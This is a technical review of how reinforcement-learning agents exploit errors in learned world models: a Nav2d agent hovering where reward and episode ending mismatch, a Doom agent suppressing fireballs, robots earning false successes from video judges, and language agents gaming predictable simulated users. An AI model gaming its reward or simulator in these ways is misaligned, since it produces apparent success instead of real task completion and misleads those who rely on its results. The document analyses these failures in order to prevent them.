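In a second test, Schiewer and colleagues placed the disc at random positions in a ring around the goal and used a handwritten optimal policy to steer it in. This gave them real episodes of similar average length in which the disc approached the goal from every direction. They then started imagined rollouts from these episodes, after a warm-up of four steps for the single-level model and one step for the upper-level model.

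From there, each rollout continued in one of two ways. The model received either the remaining recorded actions, compressed into abstract actions for the upper level, or actions chosen by the reward-maximising agent. The researchers plotted every step with a positive reward in red and every step with a predicted ending in orange, at the disc's predicted position. Stronger predictions had more opaque marks. If the model has learned the task correctly, the red and orange regions should cover the same area.

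| Model | Recorded actions | Agent's own actions |
|---|---|---|
| Single-level | Regions overlap | Regions overlap |
| Upper-level | Regions overlap | Severe mismatch |

This is the best evidence in the study, because within the bottom row the model and the starting episodes are the same and only the later actions differ. With recorded actions, the upper-level model predicts reward and the episode's ending in the same places, so it has learned that they belong together, at least along ordinary routes into the goal. With the agent's own actions, it predicts reward in places where it does not predict an ending.

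The result also suggests that the error may depend on more than whether the disc is in a thin strip of floor where the model lacks data. The reward and ending decoders read the model's internal state, which depends on the preceding actions as well as the disc's position. Two rollouts can reach the same predicted position with different internal states, and the decoders may then give different outputs. Schiewer and colleagues also compared imagined states with a library of familiar ones and found that the upper-level agent's actions led to less familiar states, which supports this reading. The reward and ending borders may therefore coincide after a familiar action but separate after an unfamiliar one, even at the same position.

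However, the test does not completely rule out the simpler explanation. The recorded actions come from a policy that goes straight into the goal, whereas the agent's actions make it hover at the edge. Each upper-level step covers eight real ones, so a direct route would usually jump over a thin strip. The recorded actions could then give a correct result even if the model were wrong throughout the strip.

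A closer control would use real episodes in which the disc hovers at the edge. One could compress the actions from those episodes, replay them in the upper-level model and check whether the regions still overlap. If they did, the agent's unfamiliar abstract actions would be the cause, but if they separated, the small amount of data at the edge would be enough to explain the fault.

The published result is also a set of plots with no measure of the overlap, so the reader has to judge it by eye. The plotted positions are themselves predictions. For the upper level, the lower-level decoder translates a predicted goal into a position, and it may do so incorrectly when the internal state is unfamiliar. The plots are therefore better evidence that the agent finds reward without the episode ending than of exactly where on the plane it does so.

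### Why new data do not repair the upper-level model

Model exploitation usually corrects itself once the agent tries its new behaviour in the real environment, and the single-level agent's falling share is consistent with this. If its model wrongly predicts that an action near the goal will give a reward without ending the episode, the agent takes that action and the system records what actually happens. The next round of training then corrects the prediction for that action.

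On the upper level, it can fail because the action recorded in the training data is not the one the agent chose. Schiewer and colleagues explain the failure as follows, where A is the chosen abstract action and B is the recorded one.

1. Near the goal, the upper-level agent chooses abstract action A, for which the model wrongly predicts a reward and no ending.
2. The model's prediction becomes a goal, and the lower level carries out eight real actions to reach it.
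3. The system stores these actions with the real rewards and ending flags.
4. The autoencoder compresses the eight stored actions into an abstract action B, which differs from A.
5. The upper-level model learns what really follows B. Its prediction for A remains uncorrected, and the agent can choose A again.

A and B can differ because nothing in the system forces them to match. The lower level tries to reach a predicted state, and many sequences of eight actions may lead there or close to it. Some abstract actions may also have no real counterpart. Suppose an abstract action consists of two numbers between −1 and 1, but every real chunk is encoded as numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The agent can still choose 0.9 and −0.8. No recorded chunk would have that code, so collecting more episodes would not add training examples for it.

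According to Schiewer and colleagues, limiting the range of abstract actions doesn't solve this, because the range can still contain gaps. If the autoencoder later spreads its codes more evenly, the agent may find other exploitative actions. They also expect the problem to get worse when the agent takes several unusual actions in a row, since each one can lead the model to a less familiar state.

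The same process could explain why the agent hovers in the real environment as well as in its model. A wrong prediction at the border becomes a goal there, and the lower level may reach that goal quite accurately. The system then records a real chunk with an average reward of −0.01 and no ending. This chunk is evidence that the prediction was wrong, but the system files it under B.

The account with A and B appears only in the journal version. In the preprint, Schiewer and colleagues already propose that the agent chooses actions outside the training data, but they do not describe the re-encoding. They also say the flaw is hard to fix without direct control over how real actions become abstract ones.

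*Beyond a single latent space* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in a two-level planner. When a model learns its abstract actions only from encoded pieces of recorded data, those actions may behave badly if the planner can search all possible values. During planning, the abstract action is a set of numbers to optimise, and the encoder does not check whether they correspond to any real sequence. This supports the general argument, but not the specific claim that it happened in Nav2d.

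Schiewer and colleagues don't report the distance between A and B, which is needed to test that claim. The system has both at every upper-level decision, so it could log them. The explanation holds only if the distance is large or the model's predictions change sharply between the two. Neural networks usually generalise to nearby inputs, so if B is close to A, learning the true outcome of B should largely correct the prediction for A as well. Schiewer and colleagues used a type of autoencoder that they expected to help by making nearby abstract actions lead to similar predictions, but they still report the exploit. That may mean the distances are often large.

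### The other tasks and the performance gap

The upper-level model may make equally wrong predictions in standard Nav2d and Pointmaze, but in both the agent has little to gain when the model fails to predict the end of an episode. Standard Nav2d has no goal reward to repeat, and Pointmaze actually rewards the agent for staying at its target.

Schiewer and colleagues' results roughly fit this. In standard Nav2d, the hierarchical agent learned somewhat more slowly than the single-level agent but matched its final performance with two of the four abstract action sizes. In Pointmaze, the two agents performed very similarly, although the single-level agent again learned faster at first. The hierarchical agent had clear trouble in modified Nav2d, where staying at the border earns reward only in the model.

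The other two tasks fit this explanation less well. In Reacher, where a two-jointed robot arm has to move its tip to a target, the hierarchical agent stayed slightly behind throughout training. In HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, the gap was larger than in any other task. But HalfCheetah episodes end only at a time limit, so the agent has no goal where it could collect reward without ending the episode, and a border mismatch like the one in Nav2d can't explain the gap.

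Schiewer and colleagues strongly suspect that some form of model exploitation also occurs in Reacher and HalfCheetah. They treat the performance gap as support for this, but it is weak support because they also suggest several other causes. A hierarchical system has more parts to train, which would slow its early learning in any task. Large abstract actions are harder to explore. In HalfCheetah, the upper level makes a decision only once every four steps, which may be too slow for a task that depends on timing. Videos showed that the agent had learned to move the individual legs but often couldn't coordinate them, so the runner rocked back and forth without getting far.

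The performance curves also average only three training runs per setting. That is enough to see a large gap, such as the one in HalfCheetah, but chance could easily explain small differences, such as those between two sizes of abstract action.

Schiewer and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis, and they tested it by observing the agent and its model, without changing the suspected cause. A more direct experiment would leave modified Nav2d unchanged and replace the upper-level model's prediction of when the episode ends with the true rule, applied to the predicted position. It would also have to remove any positive rewards the model predicts outside the goal, because otherwise the agent could still collect them there without ending the episode. If the border mismatch causes the hovering, an agent trained with both corrections should enter the goal.

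## Cases where the agent is paid for staying alive or for apparent success

Replacing the learned ending with the true rule might fix the Nav2d agent, but it would probably have helped little in an older and better-known case. In the fireball game that Ha and Schmidhuber modelled in 2018, a scenario from the video game Doom, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from attacking, and the model may have predicted death correctly the whole time.

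### The Doom experiment

In the Take Cover scenario, monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room, and the player can move left, move right or stay put. The reward is the number of steps the player survives. An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about a minute, and the task counts as solved if average survival over 100 episodes is above 750 steps. In the model, only a predicted death can stop the reward before the time limit.

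Ha and Schmidhuber proceeded as follows.

1. They used their 10,000 recorded episodes of random play to train a network that compresses each image into a frame code of 64 numbers.
2. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next frame code and the probability that the player dies. The simulated episode ends when this probability exceeds 50%.
3. They evolved a small controller inside this model. It has only 1,088 weights, which turn the frame code and the network's memory directly into an action. The evolutionary algorithm tries 64 sets of weights at a time, scores each by its average survival over 16 simulated episodes, and shifts the next 64 towards those that did well.
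4. They tested the resulting controller in the real game.

In some rollouts of early experiments, the agent moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing. If a fireball started to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving, and neither of these is possible in the real game.

Movement can have this effect because one network predicts the whole next frame from the current frame, the action and its memory. The model keeps no separate records of the player, the monsters and the fireballs, so the player's movements can change anything in the picture. The controller also reads the network's memory directly. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine, which they say makes such tricks easier to find. The training data did little to prevent them because it came from a random policy, which survives for only about 210 steps and rarely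 moves in a deliberate pattern.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour, lists the Doom agent among those that exploited a flawed environment rather than a flawed reward. This seems right, because the designers wanted the agent to survive for a long time.

### Why a more random model gave a better agent

The recurrent network predicts the next frame code as a mixture of five bell-shaped distributions, called modes, and the model draws the code from this mixture at random. A monster might fire in one mode but not in another.

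A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Under the usual rule, the model raises each mode's probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If a monster has a 10% chance of firing at temperature 1, the chance falls to about 1.2% at temperature 0.5 and to about 3 in 10 billion at 0.1. At 1.3 it rises to about 16%.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in 100 episodes of the real game.

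| Temperature | Average steps survived in the model | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the agent nearly always reached the time limit in the model but did no better than random movement in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at this temperature the monsters fail to fire no matter what the agent does. Strictly speaking, the agent is not exploiting anything, because almost any controller would get a near-perfect score in the model. Evolution therefore does not select for the ability to dodge.

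At higher temperatures, fireballs appear more often and move less predictably. Movements that suppress them in one rollout may then fail in the next, because each step includes random changes that the agent cannot control. The algorithm scores controllers by their average over 16 episodes, so a trick that works only occasionally will probably score lower than actually dodging the fireballs.

The extra randomness also makes the model harder than the game, and the player sometimes dies in the model for no visible reason. This is presumably why the agent trained at 1.15 survived longer in the real game than in the model. At 1.30 the model was too difficult for the agent to learn as much, and its score in the real game fell to just above the 750-step threshold. Its scores varied less, though, with a standard deviation of 139 steps compared with 556 at 1.15.

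The jump in real scores between 0.50 and 1.00 is far too large to be chance. The advantage of 1.15 over 1.00 is less certain, because each row appears to describe a single trained agent, and another training run might give a different order. The agent trained at 0.10 scored 17 steps below random, a difference small enough to be chance, although Ha and Schmidhuber describe it as worse than random.

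Scores in the model would have been a poor basis for choosing the temperature, because the two agents that scored highest there were the two worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by testing in the real game.

### A wrong ending or a wrong state

A model can miss a death in two ways. It may correctly predict that a fireball hits the player, but give a low probability of death. Or it may wrongly predict that the fireball vanishes, and so predict that the player survives. The agent gains extra reward either way, but using the game's own rule for death would fix only the first error.

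The Doom exploit seems to come mainly from wrong states. Ha and Schmidhuber describe fireballs that never appear or that disappear, not hits that fail to kill. The effect of temperature also suggests this. Changing the temperature alters how the model samples the next frame but leaves the cut-off for death at 50%, and it closed most of the gap between model and game. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the same network predicts both the frames and the deaths, and Ha and Schmidhuber don't report how often it missed a hit. To find out, someone could decode the frames into images, mark every hit by hand and count those with a predicted death probability below 50%.

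A simpler test is to give the ending predictor the real state. If it then predicts the ending correctly, the error was in the predicted state. This was true of the two simpler Flappy Bird models of Li and colleagues, which missed a crash only in frames they had generated.

In Nav2d, the reward and ending predictions conflict at the edge of the goal. Comparing them can reveal this error, but it would reveal nothing wrong in Doom, because a living player in a room without fireballs should earn reward and should not die.

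### Dreamer without an ending predictor

The original Dreamer's world model predicts rewards but not endings, so an imagined rollout continues whatever happens in it. In *Maximum Entropy Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Svidchenko and Shpilman (2021) tested Dreamer on four simulated robots in the PyBullet physics engine, where it had to learn from small camera images. It failed completely on Walker2D and Hopper. Svidchenko and Shpilman believe it failed because it did not predict endings, which an agent can trigger very easily in these two tasks.

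The explanation is plausible. If the model simply continues to predict reward after a fall, the agent has little reason to stay upright.

Dharna and colleagues describe what a robot can learn when falling over doesn't end the episode. Batra and colleagues removed this ending when training a simulated humanoid to walk. The robot immediately fell over and used its hips to slide forward, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. Their algorithm was searching for varied ways of moving, not just fast ones, and their simulator did allow the robot to continue after falling. An agent trained in a model without endings might learn something similar, but the real task would end as soon as it fell. Svidchenko and Shpilman do not describe what their failed agents did, so it is unclear whether this happened.

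Their experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the ending predictor. They scored above zero on both tasks after adding one and using it when computing returns, but they made several other changes at the same time.

- The agent could use the first observation before choosing its first action.
- They changed how the model encodes observations and enlarged the random part of its internal state.
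- The critic estimated the value of actions instead of states, with a different error measure.
- The agent sometimes took random actions to explore.
- They trained the actor only on the first state of each imagined rollout, so that it would not learn from states that lie beyond an ending.

Any of these could have contributed. The results on the other two robots do not clearly show that endings were the cause either. The changes did not improve performance on Ant, which also normally has a natural ending. Svidchenko and Shpilman suggest that Ant's ending is less ambiguous. The changes significantly improved performance on HalfCheetah, which normally has no natural ending, although PyBullet's version may have different rules. Adding only an ending predictor to the original Dreamer would be a much better test.

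### Robots trained on apparent success

Since 2025, several groups have trained robot policies inside video generators that serve as world models. The world model takes a camera image and the robot's next actions and generates the frames that should follow. A second component, the judge, classifies whether these frames show a completed task, and the policy earns its reward if the judge's output is positive.

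In *WoVR*, for example, the judge is a small classifier that outputs success when its estimated probability of success reaches 0.5. Training ignores all steps after the first success, so the same output provides the reward and ends the part of the rollout used for training. Because the reward and ending boundaries can't separate as they do in Nav2d, the agent can't collect the reward repeatedly, but it can still collect it once for a task it has not done.

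Such a false success can come from the video or from the judge. In an example of a faulty video from *WoVR*, the robot grasps an object, although the same actions fail in reality. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured the two sources of error separately in *World-VLA-Loop*. Their model generates frames and predicts success from the same internal representation. Over eight tasks, with 50 action sequences each, the final frames showed the correct outcome 88.5% of the time on average, and the predicted reward matched it 87.25% of the time.

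They also tested leaving near misses out of the training data and replacing the built-in reward prediction with Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model that interprets images.

| Share of correct outcomes | Simulated task 1 | Simulated task 2 | Real-world task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames, full training data | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Frames, no near misses in training | 60% | 66% | 54% |
| Built-in reward prediction | 88% | 90% | 94% |
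| Qwen3-VL judging the same frames | 84% | 58% | 84% |

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so models trained on them get very few examples of near misses, such as a gripper closing just beside an object. Liu and colleagues found that existing video models often show a success after such an error.

These percentages reflect errors in both directions, so they are not false success rates. But even a fairly accurate model can produce many false successes if the robot usually fails. In one task, pushing a cube into a dustpan, the reward prediction was correct 78% of the time and the untrained policy succeeded in 26.7% of real attempts. If the model has the same error rate on successes and failures, then in every 100 attempts it correctly labels about 21 as successes and wrongly labels about 16 as successes. About 44% of the apparent successes would then be false, even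 before the policy learns to exploit the model's errors.

The training method can make this worse. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge and compares eight rollouts of the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one rollout in eight counts as a success, it gets a weight of about 2.5. If seven do, each gets about 0.35. A false success has seven times as much influence when it is the only success in its group as when it is one of seven.

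Liu and colleagues report a case of exploitation in the cube task. After a first round of training in the model, the policy sometimes moved the gripper in front of the cube, and the model predicted the outcome of this movement badly. They call this reward hacking, but it is closer to model exploitation because the intended reward was correct. They don't report how often it happened. The policy's real success rate still rose from 26.7% to 40%, then to 53.3% after they retrained the model on the policy's new attempts and repeated the training. Each figure comes from only 30 attempts.

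*WoVR* reports a less specific warning sign, a success rate that kept rising in the model during training while the real success rate lagged behind, as one would expect if the policy was learning to produce false successes. The paper plots both rates but doesn't count the false successes.

In *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people examined 50 short clips generated by a robot world model and marked 18 as hallucinated, meaning that the video was unreliable. A hallucinated clip can show a false success, but it can also show a failure or an error unrelated to the outcome.

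None of these studies reports a false success rate for a trained policy. Researchers could easily measure one by taking the rollouts that the judge counted as successes, replaying their actions in a conventional simulator from the same starting positions, and counting the failures.

The available results show that training with an imperfect judge can work. On a real robot, Sharma and colleagues raised the success rate for putting an eggplant in a sink from 4% to 72%, and for putting it in a basket from 8% to 78%. Opening a drawer improved from 40% to 58%, and closing one stayed at 62%. A policy that had mainly learned to fool the judge could not have made such gains. Sharma and colleagues still warn that the judge can hallucinate and that policies might exploit false physics.

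Other groups have tried to improve the judge. *VLAW* (2026) found an off-the-shelf model too inaccurate, so it trained the model further on labelled real attempts and used a setting to control how strict the model is. A stricter judge should produce fewer false successes, but it will also miss more real ones.

When a real success goes undetected, the robot may keep moving and undo it. *World-Env* (2025) gives the example of a robot that puts a wine bottle on a cabinet, fails to stop and spoils the result. The paper's solution is a learned judge that stops the robot as soon as the task looks complete. In this example, ending the episode late makes the agent lose a success instead of giving it extra reward.

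### Language agents in simulated environments

Language agents, which complete tasks by writing text and calling software tools, can also train in a learned simulator. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses a language model to generate the replies real software would give, and trains agents on them by reinforcement learning.

The simulator has to keep track of what the agent has changed. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading language models as simulators and found them markedly less accurate on operations that change the environment than on those that leave it unchanged. This could be a particular problem for episode endings, because completing a task such as booking a flight usually means changing the environment.

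*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a result similar to the Doom temperature result, for agents trained with a language model that plays the user. When the simulated user's temperature was 0.1, the training reward rose faster and higher, but the agent became worse at the tasks. The paper attributes this to the agent learning phrasings that reliably drew hints or favourable replies from such a predictable user. More varied simulated users reduced the problem. Unlike the Doom agent at the same temperature, which had no fireballs to avoid, this agent apparently learned to exploit its simulator.

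*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a direct check for this kind of exploitation. A language model writes plans, and a simulator translates each plan into actions from a fixed list and scores the result. Human annotators accepted the translation in 79 of 92 judgements where the simulator had recorded actions, and in all 36 where it had recorded none. The disagreements were therefore all about actions the simulator had recorded, not actions it had missed.

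The researchers then showed the language model 441 pairs of plans, each with one plan that had scored and one that had not, and asked which would score higher. It could not reliably tell, which they treat as evidence that the model had not simply learned which plans the simulator scores highly. This evidence is fairly weak, because an agent can exploit a simulator without being able to predict its scores. The Doom controller, for example, did so with 1,088 weights and no ability to answer questions.

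## Choosing how the model decides that an episode is over

The Nav2d agent, the Doom agent and the robots trained in video models gained from different errors, so no single way of handling endings would have stopped all of them. A designer can write the ending rule by hand, train a network to predict endings, remove the ending from the task, or derive the reward and the ending from the same prediction. The options differ in what the designer must know about the task and in how much harm a small model error can do.

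### Writing the rule by hand

If the designer knows the terminal condition, the model can apply it to each predicted state. For simulated robots, this takes a few lines of code. With Gymnasium's default settings, a Hopper episode continues only while the torso is above 0.7 metres and leans less than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) either way. Walker2d's torso must stay between 0.8 and 2 metres high and lean less than 1 radian (about 57 degrees) either way.

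Such a rule needs no training data, and it is right whenever the predicted state is right. But because its limit is sharp, a small error in the predicted state can cause a large error in the reward. Suppose Hopper has sunk to 0.68 metres and the model predicts 0.71. An error of 3 centimetres, or about 4%, would be an excellent result in an accuracy test. But the real episode is over, while in the model the robot is still standing and earns a bonus of 1 per step. If the prediction stays at 0.71 and γ = 0.99, the bonus alone is worth about 14 over a 15-step rollout and 100 over an unlimited one.

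Random errors do much less damage than a constant bias. If the height error varied independently at each step with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, a robot at 0.68 metres would pass the test on about 16% of steps, and staying there would be worth only about 1.2. A constant bias keeps the robot alive indefinitely, and an agent that searches for high predicted returns will tend to find postures where the model has such a bias. This is probably easier in Hopper than in Walker2d, because a robot may be able to hold a lean just past 0.2 radians but could hardly hold one just past 1 radian.

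The rule also works only if the predicted state contains the right quantities. *TD-MPC2* (2023) describes a widely used world model that never reconstructs observations, so the height can't be read directly from its internal state. A designer could train a decoder for the height, but the rule would then depend on that decoder.

Other conditions are hard to write down. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) considers an outside observer who becomes more likely to stop the episode as the costs of recent steps add up. No rule based only on the current state can reproduce this, so the paper trains its predictor on windows of recent states and actions.

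### Training an ending predictor

Training compares the predicted ending probability p with the recorded flag d (1 at an ending, otherwise 0), using a loss called binary cross-entropy:

L = −[d log p + (1 − d) log(1 − p)]

When an episode really ends, the loss is about 0.1 if the model's predicted probability of an ending, p, was 0.9, 2.3 if p was 0.1, and 4.6 if p was 0.01. With enough data, the average loss is lowest when p equals the true frequency of endings in that state.

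Most recent systems, including later versions of Dreamer, work this way. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) trains one small network to predict rewards and another to predict endings, both using the same internal state as input. It also trains the critic on real episodes with their recorded endings before the agent practises in the model, so the critic's initial values include no repeated reward. *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023), which estimates how well a policy would do from recorded data alone, adds an ending predictor for the Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Pen tasks. Designers therefore sometimes train a model to predict endings even where they could have written the rule.

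Endings are hard to learn to predict because an episode contains at most one. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, a run that ends in termination gives one positive example, while a run of H steps without termination gives H negative examples. If episodes last 100 steps on average, a predictor that always outputs "no ending" is right 99% of the time.

A predictor can have a serious fault even if its average performance is good. Suppose 100,000 recorded steps include 1,000 endings, 20 of which lie in a thin strip at the edge of the goal. The predictor gives a 0.1 probability of ending at those 20 steps and is right everywhere else. Its accuracy is 99.98%, it catches 98% of endings, and the 20 errors add less than 0.0005 to its average loss. Yet if the model predicts the full goal reward at each step in the strip, staying there appears nine times as valuable as entering the goal.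 The recorded data may also contain no endings in some part of the strip, in which case the loss does not constrain the prediction there.

### Correcting for rare endings

*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) trains separate reward and ending predictors for each Atari game from a fixed dataset. All the world models it compares share the same predictors, so differences in the agents' scores come from how well each model predicts the game itself. Endings are extremely rare in this data, so the paper uses two standard remedies, each with a side effect.

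The first is to give endings extra weight in the loss, as Li and colleagues did. If each ending counts w times and the true ending probability is q, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is p = wq/(wq + 1 − q). With w = 100, the predictor outputs about 50% for a state where the true probability is 1%. It catches more endings but also raises more false alarms.

The other is label smoothing, which replaces the targets 0 and 1 with less extreme values. In its usual form, a setting of 0.1 changes them to 0.05 and 0.95. The effect is small at the goal, where a remaining 5% chance of continuing raises the value of lingering from 1 to 1.05, but much larger on ordinary steps. If training uses the predicted probabilities directly, a 5% ending probability at every step leaves only a 46% chance of surviving 15 safe steps, so the agent will undervalue anything far away.

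To prevent premature endings in imagined rollouts, the paper chooses its ending predictor by precision, the share of predicted endings that are real. Precision does not account for missed endings, so a predictor that flags only ten of 100 real endings, with no false alarms, has perfect precision. If a task rewards the agent for reaching an ending or for surviving, recall, the share of real endings that the predictor catches, is more important. Precision matters more when each step is penalized and the agent would gain from a false ending.

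Recall should be calculated separately for endings near the border, but there may be too few of them to estimate it reliably. If a predictor catches all 20 endings in a test strip, its true miss rate there could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% takes 59 endings with no misses. A designer can collect more endings near the border by starting episodes in a ring around the goal, as Schiewer and colleagues did to compare the reward and ending regions.

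### How many endings a current model foresees

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured recall for a language-model agent in ScienceWorld, a set of text-based elementary science tasks. The agent has 40 steps to complete a task and earns a reward of 1 for success. Many tasks require it to "focus on" an object as its answer, and focusing on the wrong object ends the episode in failure.

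At each step, the agent proposes four actions and carries out the first. A world model predicts the text that each distinct action would produce, including a marker for completion or failure if the simulator would end the episode. A predicted completion is worth 1 and a predicted failure 0, and the critic estimates the value of any other outcome. The agent then learns to prefer the proposal with the highest value.

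Gao and colleagues count an ending as foreseen if the world model predicted it at the step where the episode really ended. They compared a model they kept training on the agent's new data with one they froze at the start.

| Measured on each agent's own steps | Updated model | Fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Next text predicted exactly | 84–86% | 81%, falling to 68% |
| Rejected commands foreseen | 99% | 97%, falling to 92% |
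| Endings foreseen | 73–75% | 49–52% |

The updated model missed about a quarter of endings even though it predicted nearly all rejected commands. This may be partly because endings are rarer. The simulator rejected 30 to 50% of the agent's commands in one group of tasks, while an episode can end only once. Some endings are also harder to predict because they depend on whether an object is the right answer. If the count includes episodes cut off at the 40-step limit, perfect recall is impossible because the model's input has no step counter.

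More data helped early but not later. Recall was already 74% in the first quarter of training and 75% in the last. The fixed model's recall stayed near 50% throughout, although its other predictions got worse as the agent reached unfamiliar states.

The fixed model gave the agent no visible benefit. The agent trained with it succeeded in 38.7% of test tasks, compared with an average of 47.2% for three otherwise identical agents with updated models and 39.3% for agents trained without a world model. Missed endings can't be the only cause of the lower success rate, because the fixed model was also worse at predicting everything else.

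The agents' mistakes are a better clue. In the same group of tasks, all of the agents initially ended around 60 to 65% of training episodes by focusing on a wrong object. This share fell to 32.5% with updated models and to 36.2% without a world model, but stayed at 62.6% with the fixed model. Yet the agent with the fixed model had learned to avoid rejected commands better than the others, and its model predicted rejections well. One would expect this pattern if the agent learned from the model to avoid only the failures that the model could predict. However, this is a single training run, and Gao and colleagues did not test the effect of endings separately.

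Predicted endings were also the most useful part of the updated models. Late in training, Gao and colleagues looked at pairs of actions that had led to different real outcomes. When the model predicted that one of the two actions would end the episode, the agent's preference was right in about 95% of pairs. When it predicted that neither would, the preference was right in 55%. They don't report precision for predicted endings, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

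### Using an uncertain prediction

The designer has to decide how to use the predictor's probability. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom model ends the simulated episode when the probability of death exceeds 50%. Other systems weight all later rewards by the probability.

The choice matters a lot when an agent stays at a spot that gives a reward of 1 per step. If the predicted ending probability is 0.4 and γ is 0.99, a 50% cut-off treats the spot as safe forever and values it at 100. Using the probability as a weight gives 2.5. At 0.6, the cut-off gives the correct value of 1 and the weight gives 1.7. A cut-off works well when the predictor is confident and right, but an agent can gain a great deal by moving to a spot where the predicted ending probability is just below the cut-off.

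Weighting also has a drawback in long tasks. At γ = 0.99, a false ending probability of 1% at every step halves the value of surviving. A cut-off would ignore so small a probability.

*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) adds an ending predictor to TD-MPC2 for a simulated humanoid with 56 controllable joints. An episode ends when anything other than a foot touches the floor, or after 500 steps. During training, the system stops its value targets at the recorded endings. During planning, it has to use predicted endings, which can be noisy enough to make a plan's estimated value fluctuate. It therefore multiplies later rewards by a weight that shrinks as the predicted ending probabilities accumulate, so an uncertain ending reduces those rewards without removing them.

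The paper reports no known earlier study of how to use endings when planning with a world model. That may be true of planners like TD-MPC2, but DreamerV2 had already weighted imagined rewards by a predicted discount in 2020.

### Removing the ending from the task

Ending an episode when the agent falls helps it learn, because it does not spend the rest of the episode on the floor. But a world model must then also predict when the episode ends, and it can get this wrong. Researchers comparing model-based algorithms in 2019 called this the early-termination dilemma and listed it among three main challenges for the field. One response is to let the episode continue after a fall and use the reward to discourage falling.

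Benchmarks handle episode endings in several ways. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) describes the DeepMind Control version of Hopper, which always runs for 1,000 steps and gives no reward while the robot is down. *imitation* (2022), a library of imitation learning algorithms, runs its tests on versions of Hopper, Ant and Walker2d with the ending switched off. Other versions of Hopper and Walker2d subtract a penalty when the torso is too low.

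With a smooth penalty, small errors affect the reward much less. Suppose the reward includes a penalty of 3(z − 1.3)², where z is the torso height in metres. At the real height of 0.68 the penalty is 1.15, and at the predicted height of 0.71 it is 1.04. The 3-centimetre error that kept Hopper alive under the hand-written rule changes this reward by 0.11 per step, or about 1.5 over 15 steps instead of 14.

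But the designer has also changed the task. The robot may be able to get up again, or, if the penalty is too small, it may learn to move forward on the floor. A physical robot may not be able to continue at all after a fall.

Voelcker and colleagues tested the effect of removing the episode ending. They trained SAC, MBPO and ALM on the standard Hopper, on the same robot without the ending, and on the DeepMind Control version, with 30 runs for each. Of the three algorithms, only SAC learns without a world model.

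| Algorithm | Standard Hopper | Same robot, no ending | DeepMind Control Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Solves it | Similar return | Struggles |
| MBPO | As good as SAC or better | Struggles | No reward |
| ALM | As good as SAC or better | Similar return | No reward |

The middle column is the fairest test, because only the ending changes. That change harmed one of the two model-based algorithms and barely affected the other. The ending does not fully explain the failures in the last column, since that robot also has an extra joint and a different reward. Voelcker and colleagues also point out that TD-MPC2 does well on the DeepMind Control version, so a model-based algorithm can succeed without endings.

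But a high return does not guarantee the intended behaviour. On the humanoid tasks, *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* reports that TD-MPC2's movements became highly unrealistic when touching the floor no longer ended the episode. Voelcker and colleagues found a similar problem with DIAYN, which receives no reward from the task and tries to learn skills that are easy to tell apart. Earlier work with the ending had produced different ways of moving, but without it the robot went straight into a fixed pose for each skill and stayed there. These results suggest that the dilemma now depends on the algorithm and on what the designer wants from the agent, and isn't a general obstacle to model-based learning.

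When reaching a goal no longer ends the episode, the goal can give reward at every step, as in Pointmaze. Staying there is then the intended behaviour, and there is nothing to exploit. If the goal should still give reward only once, the state needs a flag that records whether the reward has been given. The model then has to predict the flag, and an agent can exploit a model that fails to keep it set.

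### Deriving the reward and the ending from one event

The Nav2d exploit works only where the model predicts reward without predicting that the episode ends. A designer can rule this out by having the model predict a single probability g that the agent reaches the goal, then using g as the ending probability and g times the goal reward as the predicted reward. For a continuous task like Nav2d, this is an inference from how the exploit works and still needs to be tested by experiment.

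The algebra is encouraging. The expected number of goal rewards in an imagined rollout is

g₀ + (1 − g₀)g₁ + (1 − g₀)(1 − g₁)g₂ + …

This sum equals the probability that the event happens at some point, so it cannot exceed 1, regardless of what the model predicts or how long the rollout is. This limit does not apply to a model with separate predictions.

The error can no longer make the goal look many times too valuable, but the agent may still hover outside the goal for a reward that never comes. Suppose that the model gives g = 0.1 at a spot just outside the goal, where the true value is zero. The model then predicts that the event will happen sooner or later, so lingering appears to be worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or 0.92 of the goal reward. Entering the goal is worth more than that only if it takes eight extra steps or fewer.

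In the text environment ScienceWorld, for example, Gao and colleagues' model predicts a completion marker that ends the episode and sets its value to 1, and a separate marker that ends it with a value of 0. Tasks with several endings need this distinction, because otherwise a failure would earn the goal reward. The judges that give robots their reward in video models also end the episode, but a robot can still earn one reward for a false success.

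The method does not help with survival tasks. In Hopper, the agent earns a bonus on every step that does not end the episode, so if the model misses a fall, the agent gets the bonus for that step and can keep earning more.

### Matching the option to the task

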